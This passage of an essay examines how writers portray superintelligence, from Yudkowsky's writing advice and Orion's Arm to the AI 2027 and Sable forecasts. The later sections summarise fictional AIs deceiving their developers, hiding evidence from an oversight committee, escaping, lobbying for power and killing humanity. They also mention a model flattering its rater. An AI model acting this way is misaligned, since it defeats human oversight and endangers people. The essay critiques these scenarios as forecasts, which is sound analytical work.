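There are also two general reasons to expect even a superintelligence to make serious mistakes. First, a mind learns little when everything turns out as it expected, so one that is still learning a subject must sometimes be wrong about it. Second, there is always a harder problem. A more capable mind will take on more ambitious projects, as an improving chess player goes on to face stronger opponents, and some of those projects will be too hard for it.

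Failures needn't do harm, though. AlphaZero made its early blunders in games against itself, and a superintelligence could likewise rehearse many of its plans in simulation. It could also decline a project that seemed too risky. But it couldn't rehearse properly against a rival whose abilities it didn't know, and a rival might not let it decline. Its mistakes could then be very serious, because it would be acting on a much larger scale than any person can.

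This gives a novelist a good reason to let a superintelligence fail, but not to have it fail wherever the plot needs it to. A mind that makes mistakes on the hardest problems it can find might never make a mistake that a reader could notice.

Machines that outperform people sometimes have surprising weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found with another program. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board, a tactic that a human opponent would probably have noticed. KataGo plays only Go and can't examine its own weaknesses, whereas a superintelligence could look for its own and repair them, though it might not find them all. A writer who wants to use such a weakness should establish it in the story,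 as Vinge did with the blind spots in the Blight, so that the failure doesn't seem to happen only for the author's convenience.

A fictional superintelligence can believably fail because it lacks a fact or because the problem is too hard, and it can believably do things that appal us because its goal is different from ours. But if it has the facts and the goal, it can't believably overlook something that most readers would see at once. It is therefore believable that a superhuman mind would ruin Stephen's marriage, but not that its plan to separate couples would leave two men who are married to each other on the same planet.

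## Writers' rules for clever characters: Yudkowsky's guide and Orion's Arm

An author can keep a superintelligence from seeming stupider than the reader by leaving obvious blunders out of its plans. Making it seem cleverer than the reader also takes good ideas, and several writers have published advice on where to get them.

Yudkowsky's advice is probably the best known. In *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, katydee (2014) told LessWrong's readers that Yudkowsky had recently finished setting it out in a series of blog posts. He was then close to finishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction in which a scientifically educated Harry investigates magic by experiment. In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue that discusses why he wrote the story, the character Eliezer says he is unhappy with the supposedly intelligent people in fiction and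 wants to see such characters "done right just once".

Yudkowsky complains mainly about film geniuses, whom he thinks scriptwriters create without doing any thinking themselves. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, describes the usual film genius as somebody who has memorised a lot of scientific facts.

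Some writers manage without rules. When somebody showed the guide to Wildbow, who wrote the web serial *Worm*, he apparently replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

### Three ways to cheat

Vinge's law says that a character can't be much smarter than its author. In the guide, Yudkowsky describes three artifices that let an author break it by a limited amount:

- Plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters. The character has to solve it on the spot.
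- Choose only puzzles that the character can solve. The character seems to be coping with whatever happens to come up.
- Declare that an idea which looks good actually works. In real life many such ideas fail.

*Methods of Rationality* has a good example of planting. In chapter 28, Harry discovers how to transform part of an object, which other wizards think is impossible. More than eighty chapters later, when Voldemort and his followers surround him, Harry uses this ability to make a thread too thin for them to see and kills the followers with it. Yudkowsky had years to work out the solution that Harry thinks of in minutes.

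Yudkowsky stopped the story just before Harry's escape and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. If they failed, they would get a shorter, sadder ending. They sent in enough good answers to get the longer one. So the puzzle was fair, but this also limits how clever Harry can be, because a large group of readers could find his best idea, even though he is faster than any one of them.

Planting is harder in science fiction because readers don't know what the rules are. In *Larry Niven on science fiction mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009), the novelist says that a reader trying to solve a murder may not be able to rule out time travel, an invisible killer or an alien with an incomprehensible motive. Niven thought an author could still set a fair puzzle, "with great difficulty". A superintelligence makes the problem worse, because readers can't tell a brilliant solution from a new power unless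 the author has said what the superintelligence can't do.

Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Red-Headed League" is a clear example of the second artifice. Criminals are tunnelling from a pawnbroker's cellar towards a bank, and Sherlock Holmes confirms his suspicion by looking at the trouser knees of the pawnbroker's assistant. Doyle chose a crime that dirties the criminal's trousers and an assistant who doesn't change them, whereas real detectives also get cases where the clue has been washed away.

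Dan Wells's novel *Bluescreen* is an example of the third artifice. He describes it in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of Writing Excuses, a podcast on which novelists discuss their craft. Everyone in the book has a computer in their head, and pop-up advertisements can intrude on their vision. The heroine, a gamer and hacker, gets caught between two gangs shooting at each other. She uses the advertising system to blind them so that they can no longer attack each other. It's a nice idea, but gunmen who suddenly can't see might well keep firing and hit more bystanders, and the gangs in the book don't because Wells decided that they wouldn't.

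This is probably the most powerful of the three, and the one readers are least likely to notice. It is also the one to watch for when somebody offers a story as evidence about real machines, because an author can plant clues fairly, choose a hard puzzle, and still be wrong about whether the plan would work.

Yudkowsky says that with these artifices an author can sometimes get out more intelligence than they put in as labour, but that "You cannot get something for nothing". This works because the author's job is easier than the character's. Yudkowsky knew that Harry's problem had a solution, and could adjust the problem until it did, while Harry had to find the answer without knowing whether there was one. But the artifices can't help an author who starts with no good idea, and a character who puts a planted gadget to its obvious use just looks lucky.

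Writers can spend some of the labour arguing with themselves. In *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky says that his Harry contains so many different people that he has to name them, and that none of them is stupid. He meant this as advice about depth, and contrasted it with the cliché of a cold genius at odds with a warm but less clever self. It seems useful for writing clever characters too, since an author who has to give each voice a good argument will consider more options.

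Readers occasionally make an author's invention more ingenious by finding implications the author missed. In the interview *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr. Larry Niven*, Niven says fans have done this with his Pak protectors, very intelligent ancestors of the human race whose instinct is to defend their descendants. For example, fans found an explanation for people's poor sense of smell. If it were better, their protectors would recognize mates from other families by smell and drive them away, which would cause inbreeding.

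### A puzzle solved slowly and told quickly

Wells used Niven's method of turning months of an author's work into seconds of a character's, but on a smaller scale. He needed a few days to think of the advertisements in *Bluescreen* that his heroine thinks of in seconds.

Suppose a novelist wants a ship's computer to seem brilliant. The ship has 1,000 water tanks, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a saboteur has poisoned one of them. The computer has ten test strips that turn red an hour after touching the poison. The crew can't wait much longer than that for water, so there is time for only one round of tests.

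The novelist, who hasn't met this old puzzle before, works on it for six days:

1. Testing one tank per strip covers only ten tanks.
2. Mixing water from a hundred tanks on each strip finds the right hundred, but not the right tank.
3. Testing half the tanks, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, finds the tank with ten strips. But each test has to wait for the one before, so it takes ten hours.
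4. On the sixth day the novelist sees that all ten tests can run at once, if the choice of tanks for each strip doesn't depend on earlier results. Write every tank's number in binary, the notation that uses only 0 and 1. Ten digits are enough. Give each strip one of the ten places, and put on it a drop from every tank whose number has a 1 in that place.

The values of the red strips then add up to the number of the poisoned tank. If the strips for 512, 64, 32, 4 and 1 turn red, it is tank 613.

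In the novel, the captain reports the sabotage and the computer answers three seconds later. It asks for ten strips and a list of drops. An hour later it looks at five red strips and tells the crew to seal tank 613. Somebody asks how it knew, and the explanation takes a paragraph. The novelist spent six days on what the computer does in three seconds, so the computer appears to think roughly 170,000 times as fast as its author.

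The writer has to judge how much of the six days to leave in. On the podcast, the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal says that early in a book she gives the character her own indecision, so that readers see the character reject one option after another. Later she does this work off the page and has the character jump to the answer, which readers accept because they have seen the earlier reasoning. She sometimes cuts steps so that the character reaches the answer just before the reader does. The novelist writing the computer could have it dismiss the halving method aloud and then skip to the drops.

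This example uses all three artifices. An earlier chapter can introduce the strips. The novelist chose 1,000 tanks because ten strips can show only 1,024 different patterns, so the method would fail with 1,100. The novelist also declared that a strip still reacts to a drop of poisoned water mixed with drops from about 500 other tanks.

The novelist thought of everything clever in the scene, so the scene shows only faster thinking. Even the crucial step uses binary numbers, which the novelist learned from other people. A novelist who had never seen them would have had to invent an equivalent, and might not have managed it in a lifetime. To show a mind that thinks better thoughts, the novelist would need an idea as far beyond today's readers as binary numbers are beyond somebody who can only count on their fingers.

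Making the puzzle harder doesn't help much. If there were 1,100 tanks and each strip showed only red or white, even a superintelligence couldn't be sure of finding the right tank. It would have to get more information, perhaps by measuring how red each strip is or by questioning the saboteur. But a person can also think of those methods, and of anything else the novelist adds.

Other advice on the podcast is about convincing readers that a character is intelligent, which doesn't require any extra ideas from the writer. Amal El-Mohtar felt she knew too little about spy fiction when writing one of two duelling time-travelling spies, so she kept her spy confident throughout. Kowal has other characters treat her heroine as a marvel. Wells warns that this raises expectations the writer must then meet, as in a horror film that spends an hour building up its monster. If the great mathematician finally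 does some mathematics and it is easy, readers are more disappointed than if they had never seen it. With a superintelligence, the expectations may be too high for any human author to meet, which is a good argument for not showing its intelligence at work.

### The ranks in Orion's Arm

Orion's Arm is a shared fictional universe that volunteers have been building online for more than twenty years. Its rules include respecting known physics and giving a logical explanation for even the most fantastic elements. The universe has many superintelligences, some of which rule large parts of the galaxy, so the volunteers have had to agree on how to portray them.

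They grade minds on a numbered scale. In outline, Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels* has these ranks:

| Rank | How the mind compares | Typical hardware or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Below S1 | Human level, including some enhanced people | Brains, ordinary computers |
| S1 | Thousands of times faster, and solves problems that nobody below can | Often a body of human size |
| S2 | Stands to S1 as S1 does to people | A very advanced cyborg body |
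| S3 | The highest rank below the "gods" | A computer the size of a moon; crude wormholes |
| S4 | A lesser god | Several moon-sized computers or huge Jupiter-sized ones; advanced wormholes |
| S5 | Perhaps the last rank with a recognisable self | Several Jupiter-sized computers; artificial universes that nobody can enter |
| S6 | The greatest known | Thousands of such computers; artificial universes that can be entered |

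Each step is also meant to bring new forms of thought that lower minds cannot conceive of. This is quality superintelligence, but the table shows how little a person can say about it. From S3 upwards, the concrete differences are the size of the computers and what they can build.

The members picture possible minds as spread over a landscape with many routes through it, where two minds of the same rank may have little in common. A longstanding member called Todd told a newcomer that they took the idea from Lem, who called the study of such things "toposophy".

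The scale's numbers are also unreliable. The newcomer, who posted as Archailectheocrat, offered to write an article from the perspective of "a bright S0.4". Todd replied that an S1 mind is equivalent to more than 15,000 human ones, so an S0.4 would be around 6,000 times as capable as a person. He doubted that the newcomer was that capable, but invited a demonstration. His calculation assumes the scale is linear. The project elsewhere describes it as logarithmic, and if each equal step multiplied ability by the same amount, S0.4 would be only about 47 times human level. Todd admitted that the decimals were fuzzy and suggested leaving them out.

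In the Orion's Arm setting, no mind can know the exact rank of one above it, and the higher minds tend not to answer when asked. *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities* takes the form of a primer by and for ordinary minds, which gives its real writers an excuse to leave out the measurements that define the higher ranks. It can still be precise about human limits. A person who sees a device with a few dozen parts remembers its general shape but not the details, and can reconstruct a train of thought only afterwards, sometimes wrongly. A writer could create an S1 character by removing these limits one at a time, much as Chiang does with Leon.

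### What contributors should and shouldn't do

The Orion's Arm canon, the set of facts that all contributors must respect, describes the whole universe from the viewpoint of ordinary people. What they know of the higher minds is mostly rumour and is "deliberately left vague". Contributors usually keep those minds offstage. In *Greeting*, lu989673 (2023) asked for stories with superhuman protagonists, and a member called Worldtree recommended treating such minds as forces of nature, with only hints and guesses about what they are really doing.

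Archailectheocrat wanted to write a more ambitious story, told by a man who becomes an S1 mind and reflects on the experience. Todd suggested that the new mind could leave a record simplified for ordinary people and remark in passing that whole libraries couldn't convey the real experience. This is the talking-down defence that Lem used for Golem, and it has the same weakness, because the new mind still has to choose what to tell them.

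The plot had a different problem. The hero had rented machines that were outgrowing his control and would overpower him in two weeks. Todd asked why he didn't call the S3 mind that had rented them to him, or another S3 mind, since either could easily deal with the machines. Minds this powerful and helpful would prevent or resolve most emergencies, so the author needs a reason why nobody calls them.

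The most useful list of failures came from a sceptic. Cronos17 (2015), in *Greetings, but I think you are trying to do the impossible*, told the members that he rarely saw superintelligence done well, and named five ways in which it goes wrong:

- **Super toys:** the character has amazing gadgets, but an ordinary person with some training could use them. His example is Batman.
- **Hidden variables:** the character knows something that the author has kept from the reader.
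- **Random mysteriousness:** the character's acts look senseless, and readers have to assume that there is a reason.
- **World ownership:** the character can think of everything the author can, so nothing in the story can ever surprise it.
- **Avoidance:** the author leaves the superintelligence out.

Todd answered the first with a rule. People can't understand or copy technology from more than one rank above them, and generally can't operate anything from a higher rank unless its makers designed it for them. They might be able to use "an S4 paperweight", he wrote, but not an S4 weylforge, one of the setting's more exotic machines. The rule stops a hero from winning with a stolen superweapon. But it doesn't help a writer depict a higher mind's thinking, and such a mind is still likely to impress readers with its machines.

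Cronos17 gives Sherlock Holmes as his favourite example of hidden variables, whereas Wells praises Doyle for giving readers the clues. "The Red-Headed League" supports both. Readers learn early that the assistant spends a lot of time in the cellar, and Holmes tells Watson that he wanted to see the knees of the man's trousers. But when Watson asks what he saw, Holmes says only that it was what he expected. Doyle doesn't mention the stains on the knees until after the arrest. An attentive reader could guess that the assistant is digging a tunnel, but can't use the stains to confirm it as Holmes does.

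Todd distinguished mysterious acts from random ones. He added that if you seem to be winning against one of the gods, either it is manipulating you or another mind of at least equal power is helping you. Cronos17 worried that this idea could lead an author to justify actual stupidity. If even a god's defeat may be part of its plan, readers can never catch the author in a mistake.

The canon is better than that answer, because it allows higher minds to make mistakes and sets conditions for their defeat. Orion's Arm's *Intertoposophic Conflict* says that people occasionally beat a mind one rank above them, and very rarely one two ranks above. Every verified defeat had a cause, such as the loser being isolated, injured, unprepared or bent on destroying itself. An author can set up any of these causes in advance, as Vinge did with the Blight's blind spots.

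The explanation for why the gods keep people around is less satisfactory. In the canon, every higher mind needs a larger number of lower ones to support it, in some way that ordinary people cannot understand. The setting needs people in it, and the members use the gods' incomprehensibility to avoid explaining why the gods need them. Banks at least gave his Minds a motive that readers could assess.

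The gods are still obtrusive, even though they are kept in the background. In *Transapients Dominating the Setting*, Todd asked for links to articles that made superhuman minds seem to be everywhere and control everything, so that he could tone them down. Another member replied that he often added such minds to his worlds as an afterthought, and that they added little of interest to the history of the ordinary inhabitants, though they did make environmental, political and economic disasters less likely. Todd pointed out that a less stable world might be an advantage for a storyteller.

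### Borrowed skill

A writer who can't produce a character's best work can sometimes get it from an expert. Kowal's novel *The Calculating Stars* is about Elma, a brilliant mathematician, but Kowal has dyscalculia, which makes arithmetic very hard. She leaves blanks in her manuscripts and asks experts, including astronauts, to fill them in. Elma explains a formula at length in only one scene, before a committee of Congress, and that formula comes from a book on travelling to Mars by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. She gets through about a sixteenth of it, and her intelligent listeners can't follow.

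Elma is better at mathematics than her author, so this gets past Vinge's law, but only up to von Braun's level. Kowal could also leave out nearly all of the formula, because readers only have to see that it is real and difficult, not understand it.

Chess is easy to borrow from because strong players leave complete records of their games. In the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, the heroine's final game follows one that Vassily Ivanchuk and Patrick Wolff played in 1993. That game was a draw, so the writers also borrowed from Garry Kasparov, who advised the series and worked out a win for her that a grandmaster had missed.

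In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL beats an astronaut at chess with moves from a real game played in Hamburg in 1910. HAL announces "queen to bishop three", but in the notation it is using, each player counts the rows from their own side of the board, so it should have said "bishop six". The filmmakers borrowed a sound attack but still had to write HAL's description of it.

Writers can now ask an AI model, as well as an astronaut, to fill in Kowal's blanks. But if the blank is a plan for taking over a company, no computer can check the answer as it could check a chess move or a proof, so the author has to use the third artifice and declare that the plan works.

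## AI 2027 and the Sable story: superintelligence in published forecasts

Two widely read scenarios from 2025, AI 2027 and the Sable story, follow a company's AI until it is far beyond human ability, then describe how it could kill everybody. A novelist can declare that a superintelligence's plan works, but these scenarios needed better grounds because their writers wanted to tell readers something about the real future.

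*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team's stated goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again the same way. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

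In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, each of which helps build the next. In March 2027, Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than any human. By September, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that its successor, Agent-4, is working against them, but a Chinese company is only two months behind. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in control.

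The other scenario is the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim much less for it. In the online supplement's *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction". They picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", according to *Why did you pick this setup?*

SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the story's opening, in which a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. It wants things that Galvanic never intended, escapes, and quietly gathers resources. A pandemic spreads across the world in waves. In the last chapter, Sable is a superintelligence with technology near the limits of what physics allows, and humanity does not survive.

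### From reasons to results

The early part of *AI 2027* explains how OpenBrain trains Agent-1, what habits the training gives it, and why it resembles a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management. It also explains how Agent-3 can think without putting its thoughts into words. Each word or word fragment carries only about 17 bits of information, whereas the network can pass thousands of numbers back to itself. Writing this takes some knowledge of engineering but not superhuman intelligence.

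Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it is the last AI in the race ending whose thinking readers can follow at any length. A long note describes the drives it picked up in training and its reasons for deceiving its makers. When it designs a successor, it has to work out which of its many conflicting wishes are really its own, a problem familiar to philosophers. AI 2027 then has Agent-4 "punt on most of these questions", so no one has to write a superhuman answer.

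Where its endings diverge, AI 2027 warns that the rest of the story guesses at the strategy of AIs that are better than the best humans in most fields. It compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, which is Vinge's principle. The team continued because the story would have lost much of its value if it had stopped at "the AI finds a way to win".

From here on, readers mostly see decisions. Agent-5 has "an excellent sense" of what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure no such evidence appears. Anyone who talks to it soon realises that it is on a completely different level and gives extremely compelling advice, but the story includes none of that advice. The race ending does quote Agent-5 suggesting a deal with a senator, but in words any lobbyist might use.

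By the time it reaches 2030, AI 2027 describes only results. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have designed a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers the prairies and ice caps with factories. The scenario spends half a sentence on why Consensus-1 kills people, which is that it finds them too much of an impediment. By 2035 the Earth has laboratories doing "enormously successful and impressive research", but the scenario doesn't describe any of their findings.

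Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately slowed down the middle of their story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It), they say they could have jumped from the opening almost directly to the final chapter. They consider such a leap entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. The final chapter concentrates on what Sable builds. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It) concedes that the particular machines are speculative, and argues that it is easier to foresee that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Nielsen made a similar choice in 1998 when he looked for limits that bind any mind.

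The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has the least believable mistake. Agent-4 falsely tells people that its research is too complicated for them to understand, a claim novelists usually make sincerely about their own superintelligences. OpenBrain then isolates several versions of Agent-4 and asks each the same questions. Their answers contradict one another, and the researchers learn that the work is difficult but not completely beyond them.

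Police question suspects separately for the same reason, so many readers would expect Agent-4 to have a common story ready. The copies' sudden loss of shared memory partly excuses them, but they could have prepared earlier. The writing team may have allowed the slip on purpose. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, agreed in a podcast interview about it, AXRP's *50* (2026), that humanity gets luckier than it should in this ending.

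### A lobbyist's skill

The AI 2027 team's best answer to Vinge's law is in a note on persuasion. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, and the team says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at these as "a typical corporate lobbyist". The note doesn't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

So if a human-level plan would be enough, the writers can supply one, which people are able to write, instead of a superhuman plan. A cleverer mind could use the same plan or find a better one.

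The argument then depends on whether the plan would work, which the team, like a novelist, can only assert. Typical corporate lobbyists haven't taken over any governments, but Agent-5 has advantages they lack, including 400,000 copies with a shared memory. In a footnote, AI 2027 supposes that the copies think 200 times as fast as people, which gives them a hundred years of thought in six months. According to another footnote, some people briefly remain better than Agent-5 at a few niche skills, because it has had only months of experience in most jobs. So the story makes a fair case that speed and numbers would be dangerous, but readers have to imagine the effect of better thoughts for themselves.

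Adam Elkus criticized this kind of plot before either scenario appeared. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he observed that in stories of AI doom "it is only human beings that encounter friction". Friction is the military theorist Clausewitz's word for everything that gets in the way of a plan. Elkus's example is Vladimir Putin, who had a dictator's power when he planned the invasion of Ukraine, but whose subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more than Putin did, yet in these stories people do whatever it wants.

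Elkus would prefer a black comedy in which a machine simulates conquering the world before trying it. Hucksters cheat the machine, much of its data turns out to be fake, and elderly homeowners block its attempts to buy property. It decides that people are too terrible to be worth ruling.

Both scenarios include some friction. A shortage of computing power holds back Agent-4's research, regulators delay new medicines, and Agent-5 puts off a coup because people might still be able to shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares say on If Anyone Builds It that they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". But Elkus mostly meant people who cheat the machine, misread it or wreck its plans by accident, and *AI 2027* has very few of them. When OpenBrain's leaders advise the President to refuse a treaty with China, he nods and the race continues. Elkus admits that none of this proves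 a superintelligence would fail. It does suggest that a lobbyist's plan would go wrong more often among real people than in the story.

### The price of a detail

Details make a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), says the scenario reminds him of Linda, a character in an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described her as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

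Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI somehow takes over the world. Lifland thinks the chance that his team guessed the AI's goals correctly was perhaps 10% or 20%, and I use 15% here. If the chances of guessing the right year and the right method are 20% each, the whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.3%. Apart from the figure for the goals, these numbers are only for illustration. But a reader who has pictured everything from the committee vote to the satellites may feel surer of the full story than of the bare statement that an AI takes over, which is over 150 times as probable.

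Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, also multiplies probabilities. He supposes that the story needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and gets a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion, so he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's result depends heavily on his assumption, made for simplicity, that the eight things are independent. If the first had a 5% chance, but its success made each of the other seven 80% likely, the chance of all eight would be about 1%, nearly 270 million times his figure. The steps in *AI 2027* clearly depend on each other, because each AI makes the next breakthrough easier. Marcus is also wrong that a single failed step would ruin the forecast, unless the forecast is this exact story, because a different breakthrough might have the same effect.

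A writer can't solve the problem by always choosing the most likely option. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it most likely won't happen, so the writer would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84%. The team tried to avoid a future that was too normal, and Lifland now suspects that they should have included more wild events, though critics would then have picked on those events.

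Yudkowsky and Soares had the same difficulty. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that nobody would believe in a story, so they left them out. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

### Calling the end without the path

Their defence is that the low probability of any one path doesn't matter if nearly all paths lead to the same outcome. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from the book. Nobody can say which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these as easy calls, and think the result of building superintelligence soon is another. *Book Review*, on the site GreaterWrong, agrees and calls the overall arc "highly overdetermined".

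This reasoning is sound when people know why the details don't matter. A lottery has known odds, and ice has always melted in hot water. Chess is a closer comparison because it involves a stronger mind. According to a review in Lawfare, the book uses the example of a chess engine, which behaves as if it wants to win whether or not it feels anything, to show what it means for an AI to have a goal. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can still bet on the engine to win because we know its goal and the rules.

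Both of these are in dispute for Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they needn't know Sable's exact goal, because nearly any goal would give it a use for the matter that people are made of and live on. That reply works if Sable's goal is more or less an accident, but not if its makers succeed in giving it a goal that includes people's welfare. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the makers could do that.

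The rules Sable faces are also unclear, unlike those of chess. Nobody knows how far a mind could get by persuasion, or how much biology it could work out before it had to do slow experiments. Starting resources matter too, since even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. A chess engine starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas Sable starts in a world where people own everything.

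More stories wouldn't settle this. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories, all showing different routes to ruin, would be even more convincing than one. But a hundred separate stories with a probability of 0.01% each add up to only 1%. Their case depends on how much probability is left for stories that end well, and a writer can't find that out by writing more stories that end badly. They seem to accept this, since they say the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

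Other storytellers can easily change the details of the Sable story. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains what a video version changed. The video left out Sable's long-term memory for simplicity. It also avoided relying on major design breakthroughs, to make the point that better versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This helps test whether the plot needs those inventions, but it can't show that the ending would stay the same without them, because the storyteller chooses the ending too.

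Lifland uses the defence more narrowly. He thinks the end is overdetermined once AIs that don't share human goals are running everything and everyone defers to them. The team considers both of its endings plausible until that point, though it thinks the race ending is more likely. The two scenarios' writers therefore agree about a great deal but disagree on how early the end becomes an easy call.

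The team also tried to write a happier ending that would still work if people needed more than a few months to make the AI safe. It couldn't find one that seemed realistic, mainly because it had trouble imagining governments that would wait that long. This is mild evidence that such an ending is unlikely, but the failure may only reflect the team's own view of politics or the difficulty of thinking of good endings.

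The defence makes a forecast hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists published critiques of the book, including one titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". If any detail can be wrong without counting against the story, people can't learn much about its reliability until it is too late. *AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates and numbers.

### Dates and missing inventions

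In July 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed back by a year and a half its median forecast for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. In November it added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year when the scenario was published, and that its medians were somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph that contained a mistake. By August 2026 it had released another project, AI 2040. The added notes are about when the AIs arrive and don't change how Agent-5 behaves.

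Marcus had objected to the dates from the start. He doubted that AI agents would be much help with research by the end of 2025, and expected systems like Agent-1 to remain buggy demonstrations for years. That prediction now looks wrong, since AI agents were discovering new mathematics by late 2026.

His complaint that the more capable agents appear by magic has held up better. The complaint is unfair in the case of Agent-3, because AI 2027 explains both techniques behind it. But the scenario accounts for Agent-4 only by saying that Agent-3 made "substantial algorithmic strides". No writer could have explained much more, since anyone who knew what the strides were could build Agent-4. The gap is therefore a good reason to be unsure when someone will make those strides, but not to think that nobody will.

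The team had more confidence in the early part of its story, which runs to the end of 2026 and largely extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It warned that its uncertainty would grow substantially once AIs were speeding up the research. Vinge expected extrapolation to fail for much the same reason. Kokotajlo's own record fits this. In August 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that got many things wrong, but foresaw AIs that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. These predictions were impressive, and none required him to predict the choices of a mind better than his own.

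### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky warned against learning about AI from stories long before he wrote one about Sable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films. They treated the films more like history than prophecy, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

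He also argued that even the most careful story can't be a proper forecast, because a novelist has to choose one outcome and can't assign probabilities to several. He illustrated this with a parody whose hero has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% chance of carrying an iron crowbar, and a 45% chance of carrying a shimmering black discus from Stonehenge.

Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was arguing about a fictional character, whose abilities Vinge had chosen to limit, possibly just for the sake of the plot.

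The same goes for Agent-5 and Sable. Agent-5's success in the story isn't evidence that AIs can take over governments by lobbying. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story is only an illustration, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning, but they also want the effect he warned about. They note that some people find the danger "feels a lot more real" when they imagine a particular path, and Lifland's team hoped for the same. A vivid story can make readers more worried without teaching them anything about AI, but it can also help them notice an obvious gap in a safeguard they had relied on, which they could check without the story.

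### Marking old science fiction

People can now compare older fiction with AI as it actually developed. James Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, listed fifteen features of real AI in three groups: how people created it, what it could do, and how they used it. Yu then marked well-known works on each feature, with a top mark of 5. These are the five highest scorers, with each group out of 10 and the total out of 100:

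| Work | Creation | Capabilities | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert A. Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
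| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Chiang's novella is about people who spend years raising digital creatures, then struggle to pay for their upkeep after the company that sold them collapses. Yu gives it full marks for human feedback and for economics. Heinlein's computer, Mike, learns what is funny from two people who sort his stored jokes. When they disagree, he tends to side with the newer of the two. Yu notes that this closely resembles a model that tells its latest rater what she wants to hear.

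The order is only a rough guide, because one person chose the features and gave the marks, already knowing how AI had turned out. The totals fit a weighting of roughly 40% for creation, 35% for capabilities and 25% for deployment. If the three groups counted equally, *Avogadro Corp* would rise from fifth to second, though Chiang would still come first.

Yu found no work from before 2017 that clearly described the design behind today's models, or the rapid progress from popular chatbots to agents that discover new mathematics. The top five works all score zero for research discovery. They are mostly about machines that learn to talk, joke, tell stories or write persuasive emails. An author who can do those things can show a machine doing them, but would have to make a real discovery before showing a machine making it.
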